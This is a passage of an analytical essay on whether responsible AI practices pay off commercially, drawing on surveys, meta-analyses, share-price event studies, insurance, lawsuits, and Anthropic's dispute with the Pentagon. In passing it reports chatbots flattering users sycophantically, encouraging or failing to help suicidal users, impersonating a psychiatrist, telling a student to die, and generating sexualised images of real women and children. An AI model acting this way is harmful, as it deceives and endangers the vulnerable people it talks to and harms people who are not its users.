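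EY's own results give reasons to doubt the answers. When EY asked executives to match five AI risks with the right controls, only 12% got all five right, and only 6% of chief executives did. An executive who can't identify the right control may not know whether the company has it. Answers also depend on who replies. After EY's first survey of 2025, an EY representative told Euronews (2025) that one in five chief executives thought they had AI risk under control, compared with a third of their senior colleagues.

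That June, EY (2025) reported that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. In its autumn survey, EY reported that the average company had put in place seven of the nine or ten measures on its list. Companies are unlikely to have improved that much in a few months, so the two surveys probably measured different things.

A researcher could avoid the bias by asking executives about safeguards and taking revenue from the company's accounts. EY couldn't do this because its survey was anonymous. One of the firm's statements described guardrails as a "catalyst" for growth, and its 2026 survey of 534 American leaders had a reported margin of error of four percentage points (EY, 2026). That margin covers only sampling error, so it would be just as small if every respondent exaggerated.

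The bias is easier to see in a 2023 survey from Ohio State University. *Responsible AI Management*, by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, reports what American companies said they did to use AI responsibly and what they said they gained from it. An association of privacy professionals emailed the survey to 35,000 people, and other groups sent it to their members. The researchers received 75 usable responses. They had asked people to take part only if they could put a value on their company's efforts, which would have excluded anyone who thought the value was impossible to know.

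Nearly 40% of respondents said their company got "a lot" or "a great deal" of value from its responsible AI programme, and nobody reported no value. Even people who described their company's programme as non-existent or not yet implemented reported some value. Only a quarter of the companies measured their performance on responsible AI, so most of the estimates must have been guesses.

Hirsch and his co-authors, whose work Cisco funded, warn that the estimates are subjective, that they don't compare value with cost, and that careful companies were probably more likely to reply. Respondents saw the most value in better products and the least in relations with employees. If that is right, responsible AI does little to help ordinary companies recruit, whatever the experiments with job advertisements found about charitable employers.

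Consumer surveys, such as those Deloitte runs, record only stated opinions. EY found that consumers were on average twice as worried as executives about whether companies follow responsible AI principles. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT at the time, so many people use products that worry them. Conjoint studies are somewhat better evidence because they ask people to choose between products at different prices.

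### Profits in a simulation

PwC, a competitor of EY, also sells AI governance services. Its *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) estimated that companies with strong responsible AI programmes reached valuations up to 4% higher, and revenues up to 3.5% higher, than companies that only met legal requirements.

PwC simulated two groups of imaginary companies over five years. The first group spent just enough to satisfy its industry's rules, and the second spent a further 10% of its AI budget on safeguards. The results depended on 22 variables, and PwC's experts supplied assumptions where it had no data.

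The assumed rate of AI incidents shows how much the experts had to guess. A public database listed 233 incidents in 2024, and PwC estimated that about a million organisations use AI, which gives a rate of about 0.02% a year. PwC then assumed that the database includes only one in ten publicised incidents, and that ten incidents stay private for each one made public. Those two guesses multiply the rate by 100, to about 2%. But 99% of executives in EY's survey reported financial losses from AI risks, so the two firms must count very different things as a problem.

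In the simulation, safeguards at best halve the 2% risk of an incident, which would reduce the chance of one over five years from about 10% to about 5%. Even PwC's less careful companies recover 90% of their value within six months of an incident. By a rough calculation, fewer incidents and faster recovery would add less than 1% to the average company's value. Most of a 4% gain would have to come from what PwC calls a "trust halo", the extra value that responsible companies have in the simulation even when nothing goes wrong. A simulation can't establish whether customers really reward companies in this way.

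Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023), in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, give a formula for such calculations. The team worked at the University of Notre Dame and IBM, which sells software for managing AI risks. In what they call a toy example, a company with $100 million in revenue pays $1 million for a system that saves it from a $6 million fine (6% of revenue) a year later. Discounted by 10% for the delay, that saving is worth $5.4 million today, so the company gains $4.4 million, or 440% of what it spent.

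This treats the fine as certain. If the chance of a fine were only 10%, the system would save $540,000 on average, and the company would lose $460,000 on the purchase. The system pays for itself only if the chance of a fine is above about 19%. Bevilacqua and colleagues do point out that the gains from a better reputation are hard to trace.

### Executives' words and companies' patents

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, used two kinds of public record rather than one person's answers. They searched 2,452 transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls from 2011 to 2021, using a list of 480 terms and a language model to record whether executives mentioned the responsible use of AI at least once.

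They then counted the patents that each company applied for in the following year and later received. They also looked at how often later patents cited these ones, and at an estimate of the original patents' market value. Their calculations control for the company's size, age, profitability, research spending, board and industry, and for the year.

Companies whose executives mentioned responsible AI had more patents, and their patents were more influential and more valuable. The main coefficient was 0.671 on the logarithm of the number of patents, which corresponds to about 1.96 times as many patents (e^0.671).

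Brief remarks by executives to analysts are unlikely to double a company's patents. The research behind a patent often takes several years, so few of the patents a company files next year can result from what its executives say this year. Xiong and colleagues also found a link with mentions from earlier years, but a company that was inventive all along would produce the same result.

The estimate shrinks a lot under other methods. When Xiong and colleagues reweighted the companies so that those that mentioned responsible AI resembled those that didn't on measured characteristics, the coefficient fell to 0.167, or about 18% more patents. Another model, meant to correct for companies choosing whether to raise the subject, gave 0.143, or about 15%. The link also held when they controlled for how much executives talked about AI in general and how innovative the company's culture was. These methods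 deal best with differences that researchers can measure.

Xiong and colleagues found no significant link between how often a company mentioned responsibility and how many patents it had, though a link would be expected if attention to responsibility produced patents. They nevertheless conclude that sustained attention benefits companies, based on the standard deviation of a company's mentions over several years. But a higher standard deviation means that attention varied more, so their positive result seems to favour companies whose attention was less steady.

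The subject that executives raised also made a difference. The table converts the coefficients into ratios.

| Subject of the mention | Patents in the next year, compared with other companies |
|---|---|
| People's control over AI | 3.3 times as many |
| Explaining AI's decisions | 3.0 times as many |
| Avoiding harm | 1.6 times as many |
| Doing good | No clear difference |
| Fairness | 0.6 times as many (weak evidence) |

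The gap between private and social returns could explain part of this pattern, because explanations help the customer, while fairness often protects people who aren't customers, such as rejected job applicants. But talking about explainable AI is very unlikely to triple a company's patents, so the ratios probably reflect which companies raise each subject more than the effect of raising it.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that attention to responsible AI leads companies to hire AI specialists and avoid erratic research spending. In their data, mentions of responsible AI were associated with both. They describe their results as associations that are consistent with a causal effect but don't prove one.

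In January 2026 the University of Westminster announced the study under a headline bolder than its findings: *Westminster research finds that companies prioritising ethics in AI are more productive and innovative*. The study didn't measure productivity. It used profit only as a control, and a company can hold many patents and still lose money.

### Fifty years of research on responsibility and profit

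Management researchers were looking for a link between social responsibility and profit long before AI became a business concern. Meta-analyses combine the results of their many studies and usually express the link as a correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means the two always rise together.

Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), in *Corporate social and financial performance*, concluded that responsibility is likely to pay. The average correlation between social and financial performance was 0.36 after statistical corrections, according to a summary by the business school TIAS (2008). *Does it pay to be good* (2009) combined 251 studies and reported a weighted average of only 0.11, with an even weaker link in studies from the latest decade.

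If responsibility and profit both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that about 62% of companies with above-average responsibility also have above-average profits. With a correlation of 0.11, the figure would be about 53.5%, compared with 50% if there were no link.

Friede, Busch and Bassen, in *ESG and Financial Performance*, drew on more than 2,200 studies and reported that roughly 90% had found a "non-negative" relation. Most of the studies found a positive relation, but "non-negative" also includes those that found no clear link. Part of the evidence came from reviews that count positive and negative results regardless of the size of the effect, a method the researchers acknowledge is less sophisticated.

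Even the small average correlation may be too high, because studies that find no link are harder to publish. *CSR and firm profitability* (Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 7,800 results from 512 studies and found a small positive link and signs of this publication bias. Rost and Ehrmann (2014) found strong though tentative evidence that researchers report positive results selectively, and only weak evidence that responsibility pays.

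*Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) found that average correlations between responsibility and profit were only about half as large in economics, finance and accounting journals as in journals on social issues in management. That could reflect stricter methods in economics, or editors in both fields who prefer the results they expect.

How researchers measure responsibility also affects the results. Orlitzky and colleagues found that profits correlate more strongly with a company's reputation for responsibility than with other measures of responsibility. Reputation may bring in customers, but people may also assume that a successful company is a responsible one. That would resemble the bias in EY's survey, since a single impression could influence both scores.

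There is less evidence about cause. Busch and Friede (2018), in *The Robustness of the Corporate Social and Financial Performance Relation*, combined 25 earlier meta-analyses and found that the relation between responsibility and profit runs both ways. Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues report smaller effects in studies that treat responsibility as the outcome, which weakly suggests that profit doesn't fully explain the link. But a third factor, such as good management, could produce links in both directions.

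*Strategic CSR* (Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2019) used 344 studies to test four ways responsibility might raise profits: a better reputation, loyalty from staff and customers, lower risk and more innovation. Together these explained about 20% of the link between responsibility and profit. The rest may come from other benefits of responsibility, or from well-run companies being both more responsible and more profitable.

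### From companies that use AI to companies that make it

Most of the companies in this research use AI rather than develop it, or have nothing to do with it. A bank that monitors its chatbot mostly protects itself and its customers, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, and it rarely loses its market to a rival because its checks took another month. A frontier developer can fall behind its rivals by waiting, and many of the people it protects will never pay it anything. A small gain for the bank from being careful is therefore poor evidence that a developer would gain too.

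The patent study comes closest because it includes technology companies, but the link was weaker for them. Mentioning responsible AI was associated with about 62% more patents in low-technology industries and only about 15% more in high-technology ones. Xiong and colleagues think technology companies already have many of these practices, so more attention adds little. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic and OpenAI had no public shareholders then and held no such calls with analysts.

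Companies that use AI are the frontier developers' customers. If safeguards improve these companies' results, they have a reason to choose models from a careful developer, and some of the benefit would reach that developer through its sales. But in the Ohio State survey, only 39% of respondents said their company reviewed its suppliers' and partners' policies on responsible AI, and only 27% said it required them to follow such policies. These companies were probably more interested in responsible AI than most, so in 2023 a developer could not have counted on many business customers checking how careful it was.

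## What AI failures have cost the companies behind them

A developer that earns little from looking careful may still take care in order to avoid losses. An AI failure can lead to lawsuits, fines or the loss of a licence, and it can drive customers away. If the company is publicly traded, researchers can estimate what investors expect the failure to cost, because the company's market value should drop by about that much when the news breaks.

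### Measuring a scandal in the share price

Share prices rise and fall every day, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An event study tries to isolate the effect of one piece of news. The researcher first uses several months of earlier data to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. The share's abnormal return on any given day is then

AR = R − (α + βM),

where R is the share's actual return, M is the market's return, β is how strongly the share normally responds to the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

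Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot maker is worth $50 billion, its α is 0 and its β is 1.2. On Tuesday a newspaper reports that the chatbot has harmed users.

| Day | Market | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.9% | −0.3% |
| Tuesday | +1.0% | +1.2% | −1.8% | −3.0% |
| Wednesday | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% |

The abnormal returns add up to −3.8%, a loss of $1.9 billion. The shares fell by only 3.2% because a rising market offset part of the loss. The total includes Monday because news can leak, and Wednesday because some investors react late.

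Even a loss of 3.8% could be luck. If a share's daily return typically differs from its prediction by 2 percentage points, its return over three days will typically differ by about 3.5 points (2 × √3), even without a scandal. But if 100 unrelated failures produced an average loss of 3.8%, the typical error in that average would be only about 0.35 points, so the loss would be very unlikely to be luck. Event studies therefore measure the average effect of many failures much better than the cost of a single scandal.

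Estimates of a company's loss also depend on the benchmark used. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, which announced delays to its new chips in July 2020. Its shares fell and those of its rival AMD rose, so an industry index that includes AMD would make Intel's predicted return too high and its loss look too big. If a disaster hurt every AI developer, the index would fall too, and the developer responsible would seem to have lost less than it did.

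An event study also measures only the losses shareholders expect to bear. If a model helps criminals rob strangers and nobody can make the developer pay, investors have no reason to sell its shares.

### From 21% to a tenth of 1%

The most alarming estimate is an average short-term loss of 21.04%, which Durongkadej, Hu and Wang reported in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024). They studied AI incidents at only five American banks and financial companies. Shares across the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

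Five companies are too few to show that an AI incident generally costs a bank a fifth of its value. Four losses of 6% and one of 81%, for example, would average 21%. The method also counts losses from any other bad news in the same days as losses from the AI incident, and with so few cases one coincidence can dominate the result. Durongkadej and colleagues found that companies with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without them. The incidents may have contributed to that, but a bank already in trouble might also spend less on checking its systems and so have more incidents.

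*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) covers 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, which give a much more reliable average than a few cases would. Share prices fell after the failures, more at small companies than at large ones. Inaccurate AI systems cost shareholders the most, followed by unsafe ones and those that violated privacy, while unfair ones cost the least. That order fits the gap between private and social returns, since the people harmed by an unfair system are often not the company's customers.

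Fines should be easier to study because regulators publish the amounts. In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (2023), Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat examined 31 fines that they describe as punishments for violating AI ethics. They found a statistically significant fall in the share price in only three cases, and concluded that companies can decide that a fine is worth paying.

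The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers chose fines of at least €450,000 under the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, against companies with listed shares. They didn't require the cases to involve AI, and their list includes British Airways and the supermarket chain Carrefour. They also added up returns over 11 days, a measure so noisy that a 20% loss for the owner of Ticketmaster was not statistically significant. Their 31 results average a loss of 2.1%, slightly more than the 1–2% they give as typical for corporate misconduct, but in so small a sample that average could be due to chance. The study therefore can't show whether investors ignore such fines or punish companies for them.

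Even the three significant results look doubtful. One is a loss of nearly 9% for Google's parent company around a €5 million fine in March 2020, when markets were crashing because of the pandemic. Another is a 13% loss for Amazon around a €746 million fine that the study dates to February 2022, although Amazon had disclosed it in July 2021.

*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) covers 44,859 news items about environmental, social or governance misconduct at 2,309 listed American companies from 2007 to 2020, a sample large enough to detect very small effects. The average abnormal return was −0.08% over three days and −0.12% over seven. For the sample's average company, worth about $75 billion, that is a loss of $60 million to $90 million.

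Investors reacted more strongly when influential media reported serious misconduct, with an average loss of 0.22% over seven days. They showed no clear reaction to stories in minor outlets. After at least a quarter of the news items, the company's shares beat predictions by more than 2% over the week, so a manager who looked at a few past scandals could easily conclude that scandals cost nothing.

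The sample covers all kinds of misconduct, so it is only a rough guide to AI failures. The significance tests also seem to treat each news item as independent, but the sample has about 13 items per trading day, and the same events often affect companies that are in the news at the same time.

In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied cyberattacks and similar incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found an average share-price loss of 0.89%. The loss was significant well below the 1% level in ordinary statistical tests. It was no longer significant after they corrected for similar companies' shares moving together and for shares becoming more volatile when important news arrives.

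The estimated loss was as large as before, but the researchers could no longer confidently rule out chance. Some kinds of incident still stood out. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%. Customers and patients have a grievance when a company loses their records, and in many countries they can sue. Investors may therefore be reacting to whether somebody can make the company pay.

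### What companies tell investors

Investors can react only to failures they hear about, and companies rarely volunteer the information. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well this rule captures harm from AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, then used Anthropic's Claude models to sort both by type of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human's.

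For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not add it in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, compared with 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

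In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful output of that kind. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention any such risk in its filings, before or afterwards. The chatbot's behaviour could drive away Alphabet's customers, but the Turkish publishers had little power over the company.

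Chance doesn't explain the gap. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly reassigned the types of risk among each company's incidents, they found that companies would have disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance, compared with the actual 1%. Companies also failed to disclose the relevant risk in 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved criminals running fake advertisements on a platform. The victims lose the money, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

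Disclosure has improved since ChatGPT appeared. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of harms to society barely improved, and 96% of those incidents since the start of 2024 have no matching disclosure. Companies also tend to give general warnings rather than report actual failures. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and rewrote their warnings with specific details in response to only about 1%.

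A missing disclosure doesn't prove that a company broke the law. An incident that matters a great deal to its victim may be too small to affect the value of Amazon or Apple, and the researchers had no data on what the incidents cost, only on what companies disclosed. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

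AI incident databases have gaps because they depend mostly on news reports. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors by AI systems since 2010. Four major incident databases contained none of them.

Even when an incident becomes public, the company often says nothing. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in one database and found responses from those involved in only 48, or 5%. Editors began recording responses only in 2023, so the true figure is probably higher, but the recorded rate among newer incidents was still only 5.8%. Knowing who was responsible didn't reliably lead to a stronger response. Many incidents at large technology companies drew little or no formal response, while fake images and videos by unknown people produced some of the strongest demands for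 new laws.

### Robotaxis and the power to suspend a permit

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators concluded that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber's poor risk assessment had contributed to the crash. The state suspended Uber's tests, and the company settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only one convicted. Richards and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 24 sources of risk behind the accident, including organisational and cultural ones.

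Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Uber's main business survived comfortably. The company had gone public in 2019 at a valuation of more than $70 billion.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had no such business to fall back on. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Twenty-two days later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the accident.

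The fines came to only about $2 million. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its service in its most important market. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was probably one of several causes of the closure.

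Alphabet's Waymo kept growing. Its own researchers estimated that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $126 billion. We would expect this if safety paid, but Waymo had also started earlier than its rivals and had a very rich parent, which allowed it to expand slowly. Three companies are too few to separate these explanations.

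The robotaxi cases show that regulators can penalize a company quickly. California took Cruise's cars off the road without first having to prove in court that the company owed anyone damages. Chatbot developers don't need a permit like the one Cruise held, so the main threat they face is usually a lawsuit.

### Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, and it was valued at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The lawsuit alleged that the company failed to alert a parent or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts to its chatbots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Families in several other states filed similar lawsuits.

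The first lawsuits didn't stop Character.AI from growing. In 2025 it expected annualised revenue to rise from about $30 million to $50 million by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company's strongest response to the lawsuits was a ban on teens talking to its chatbots, which Nolan (2025) reported that October, about a year after Garcia sued, in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

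In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the families' cases. The court filings contained no terms and no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The families may have received a lot of money, but no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists Character.AI's two founders among those likely to settle. Kentucky sued the company the same month, and was the first state to bring such a case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

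Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company would probably have been in serious trouble even without the lawsuits against it, because it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* attributes these losses to the cost of computing power and AI specialists. Revenue was only about $4 million a month, if it did reach $50 million a year. The lawsuits must still have made it harder to find new investors, and Character.AI hoped to use the bankruptcy to settle all the legal claims together.

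Some people who had profited from Character.AI's growth took money out before Garcia sued. In August 2024, Google agreed to license the company's technology and hire its founders and many of its researchers. The licence fee was $2 billion and helped to buy out early investors, according to OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024). Futurism puts the whole deal at $2.7 billion.

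In 2026, much less money remained for anyone with a claim against Character.AI. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported on 2 December that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, would buy the app, and Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence. If the court approves both deals, they will raise $44.7 million in cash. Character.AI had estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million.

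This is the problem of the bankrupt lab from the two-lab example, except that the families also sued Google, a much richer company. Victims of a start-up with no such partner would have to share its remaining assets with its other creditors if it went bankrupt.

Users may also lose privacy in the sale. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that the state attorneys general who object to the sale say some chats mention self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' conversations will move with the app, and the attorneys general say the contract doesn't oblige the buyer to honour earlier privacy policies or requests to delete data.

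### Growth after harm

OpenAI, which is much larger than Character.AI, has faced similar accusations and suffered far less damage. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 led to bad publicity but no obvious lasting loss of customers. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million that month to 800 million by October.

The lawsuits over users' deaths could be more expensive. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. They alleged that the model had encouraged him, and they cited the company's shortened safety tests. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Other users and families brought seven more cases in November. These suits concern GPT-4o's behaviour over many months, so they don't show what the faulty April update cost.

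ChatGPT kept growing after the scandal, which did not drive users away, at least in the first six months. The harm may still have cost OpenAI money, because the company might have grown faster without it and could have to pay damages years later.

The people harmed by xAI's chatbot Grok were often not its customers. Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images in 11 days. On 6 January, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors.

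Investors had probably agreed to most of that deal before the scandal, so it is weak evidence that they didn't care. Regulators posed a greater threat. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X that month. Ofcom can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Such a fine would make the company pay for harm to people who had no business relationship with it. However, opening an investigation doesn't mean that Ofcom has found the company broke the law, and the maximum fine is a poor guide to what a regulator will impose.

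The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also hurt outsiders, but the victim was a technology company that could investigate the attack and make itself heard. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users when AI harms them. The pause in training that followed the break-in delayed OpenAI's work almost immediately. California later sued the company over the incident. The break-in is established, but a court must decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

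### Late costs and reluctant insurers

A penalty deters a company only if managers take it into account when they decide whether to release a product. Suppose that launching a chatbot a month early would earn $20 million but create a 20% chance of having to pay $100 million in damages four years later. The expected payment is also $20 million, but if the company discounts future money by 10% a year, that payment is worth only $13.7 million today, so the company gains by launching early. A manager who expects to leave before then has even less reason to wait.

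The chance that a company pays for harm its model causes may be far below 20%, since many victims never find out which company's model harmed them, can't prove it, or can't afford to sue. Courts rarely award enough to make up for the failures that go unpunished.

Legal pressure sometimes changes what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. But the system had been running for about a decade by then. Courts can stop a practice like that even when they act late, but they can't undo the help a model has already given someone in building a weapon.

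On this evidence, the costs of failure come soon enough to give a company good reason to protect customers' data and to obey a regulator that can suspend its permit. But they are much too slow and uncertain to protect strangers from a developer that is in a hurry and has large profits at stake.

Trout's idea of bringing the cost forward through insurance works only if insurers will cover the risk. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, began offering insurers optional general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI.

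Insurers have good reason to worry about AI, because one fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay much more than $12 million. But suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that it fails and costs every one of them $100,000. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in the year of the failure the insurer owes $1 billion.

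These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than the developers. A shop that can't insure its chatbot has more reason to choose a reliable model, or to ask the developer to accept liability in the contract. A large customer might get the developer to agree, but a small one probably has to accept the standard terms. Either way, this pressure protects third parties only if they can make the shop pay for harm the chatbot causes them.

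Some specialist insurers have started selling the AI cover that other insurers are removing. Armilla offers policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. It assesses the system before agreeing to cover it, and a careless assessment puts an insurer's own money at risk.

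## Anthropic as a test of whether a reputation for safety brings business

Being careful can help a developer avoid losses, and it could also attract customers. Anthropic is the natural company to examine because it ranks highest in the AI Safety Index and, since it filed to sell shares in October 2026, outsiders can read its accounts. In February 2026 it also refused something a powerful customer wanted. A sudden event like that can reveal more than years of steady growth, although this one changed several things at once.

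### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. By the winter the two sides were arguing about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The Pentagon wanted access "across all lawful purposes", according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

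The talks collapsed, and in late February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and the company lost its contract. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman admitted a few days later that the company had rushed the deal.

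In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally keeps for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A contractor that prefers a single AI supplier might then drop Claude altogether, so Anthropic could lose customers who had no objection to its rules.

The Pentagon had made two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the cases, explains that the government needed to win only one of them. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the first designation, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking in public. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington,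 D.C., upheld the second by two votes to one.

The majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges held that the supply chain risk label depends on a company's conduct, not its motives. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse one the military considered necessary, which made the safeguards a defect in the product for this buyer.

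Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse expected the court to grant the request because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

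The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which would go well beyond the two exceptions that caused the dispute. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed, so it evidently found the model useful regardless of its view of the company.

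### Uninstalls and downloads

The public reacted the same weekend. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling the daily number in two days.

These percentages mean little without the size of each app's audience, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was then about 60 times as large as Claude's. If ChatGPT had 60 million mobile users and Claude had 1 million, and one ChatGPT user in a thousand deleted the app on a normal day, there would normally be 60,000 deletions a day. A 295% rise would add 177,000 deletions that day, about 0.3% of ChatGPT's users. If all of those people moved to Claude, its audience would grow by nearly 18%.

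A protest can therefore help a small company a lot while barely hurting the large one it targets. OpenAI would have little reason to change its behaviour over a loss of 0.3%.

The uninstalls are better evidence of disapproval than the downloads. The dispute put Claude in the news, and some people who had never heard of it probably downloaded it out of curiosity. But even those who deleted ChatGPT in anger may have been reacting to President Trump, or to any company that works for the military. Others may have been protecting themselves, like the participants in the pricing experiments, since mass surveillance inside the United States would affect American users directly.

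On 24 February, the same week that it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause dangerous development. That change arguably had more to do with catastrophic risk than the contract did, but it appeared in a long policy document, and the download figures show no sign that it put people off. If the public mostly notices open conflicts, a company can improve its reputation for safety while weakening its safety rules.

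People can easily delete a free app and reinstall it a few days later. Daily downloads don't show whether the new users stayed or paid. The useful figure would be the share of that weekend's new Claude users who were still active six months later, compared with the share for those who joined in an ordinary week.

Free users can still be worth money to Anthropic. The company called them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its share prospectus, because people who like Claude at home push for it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Some February downloads could have led to business contracts by the summer, though those contracts would be very hard to trace to the dispute.

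### Revenue before and after the dispute

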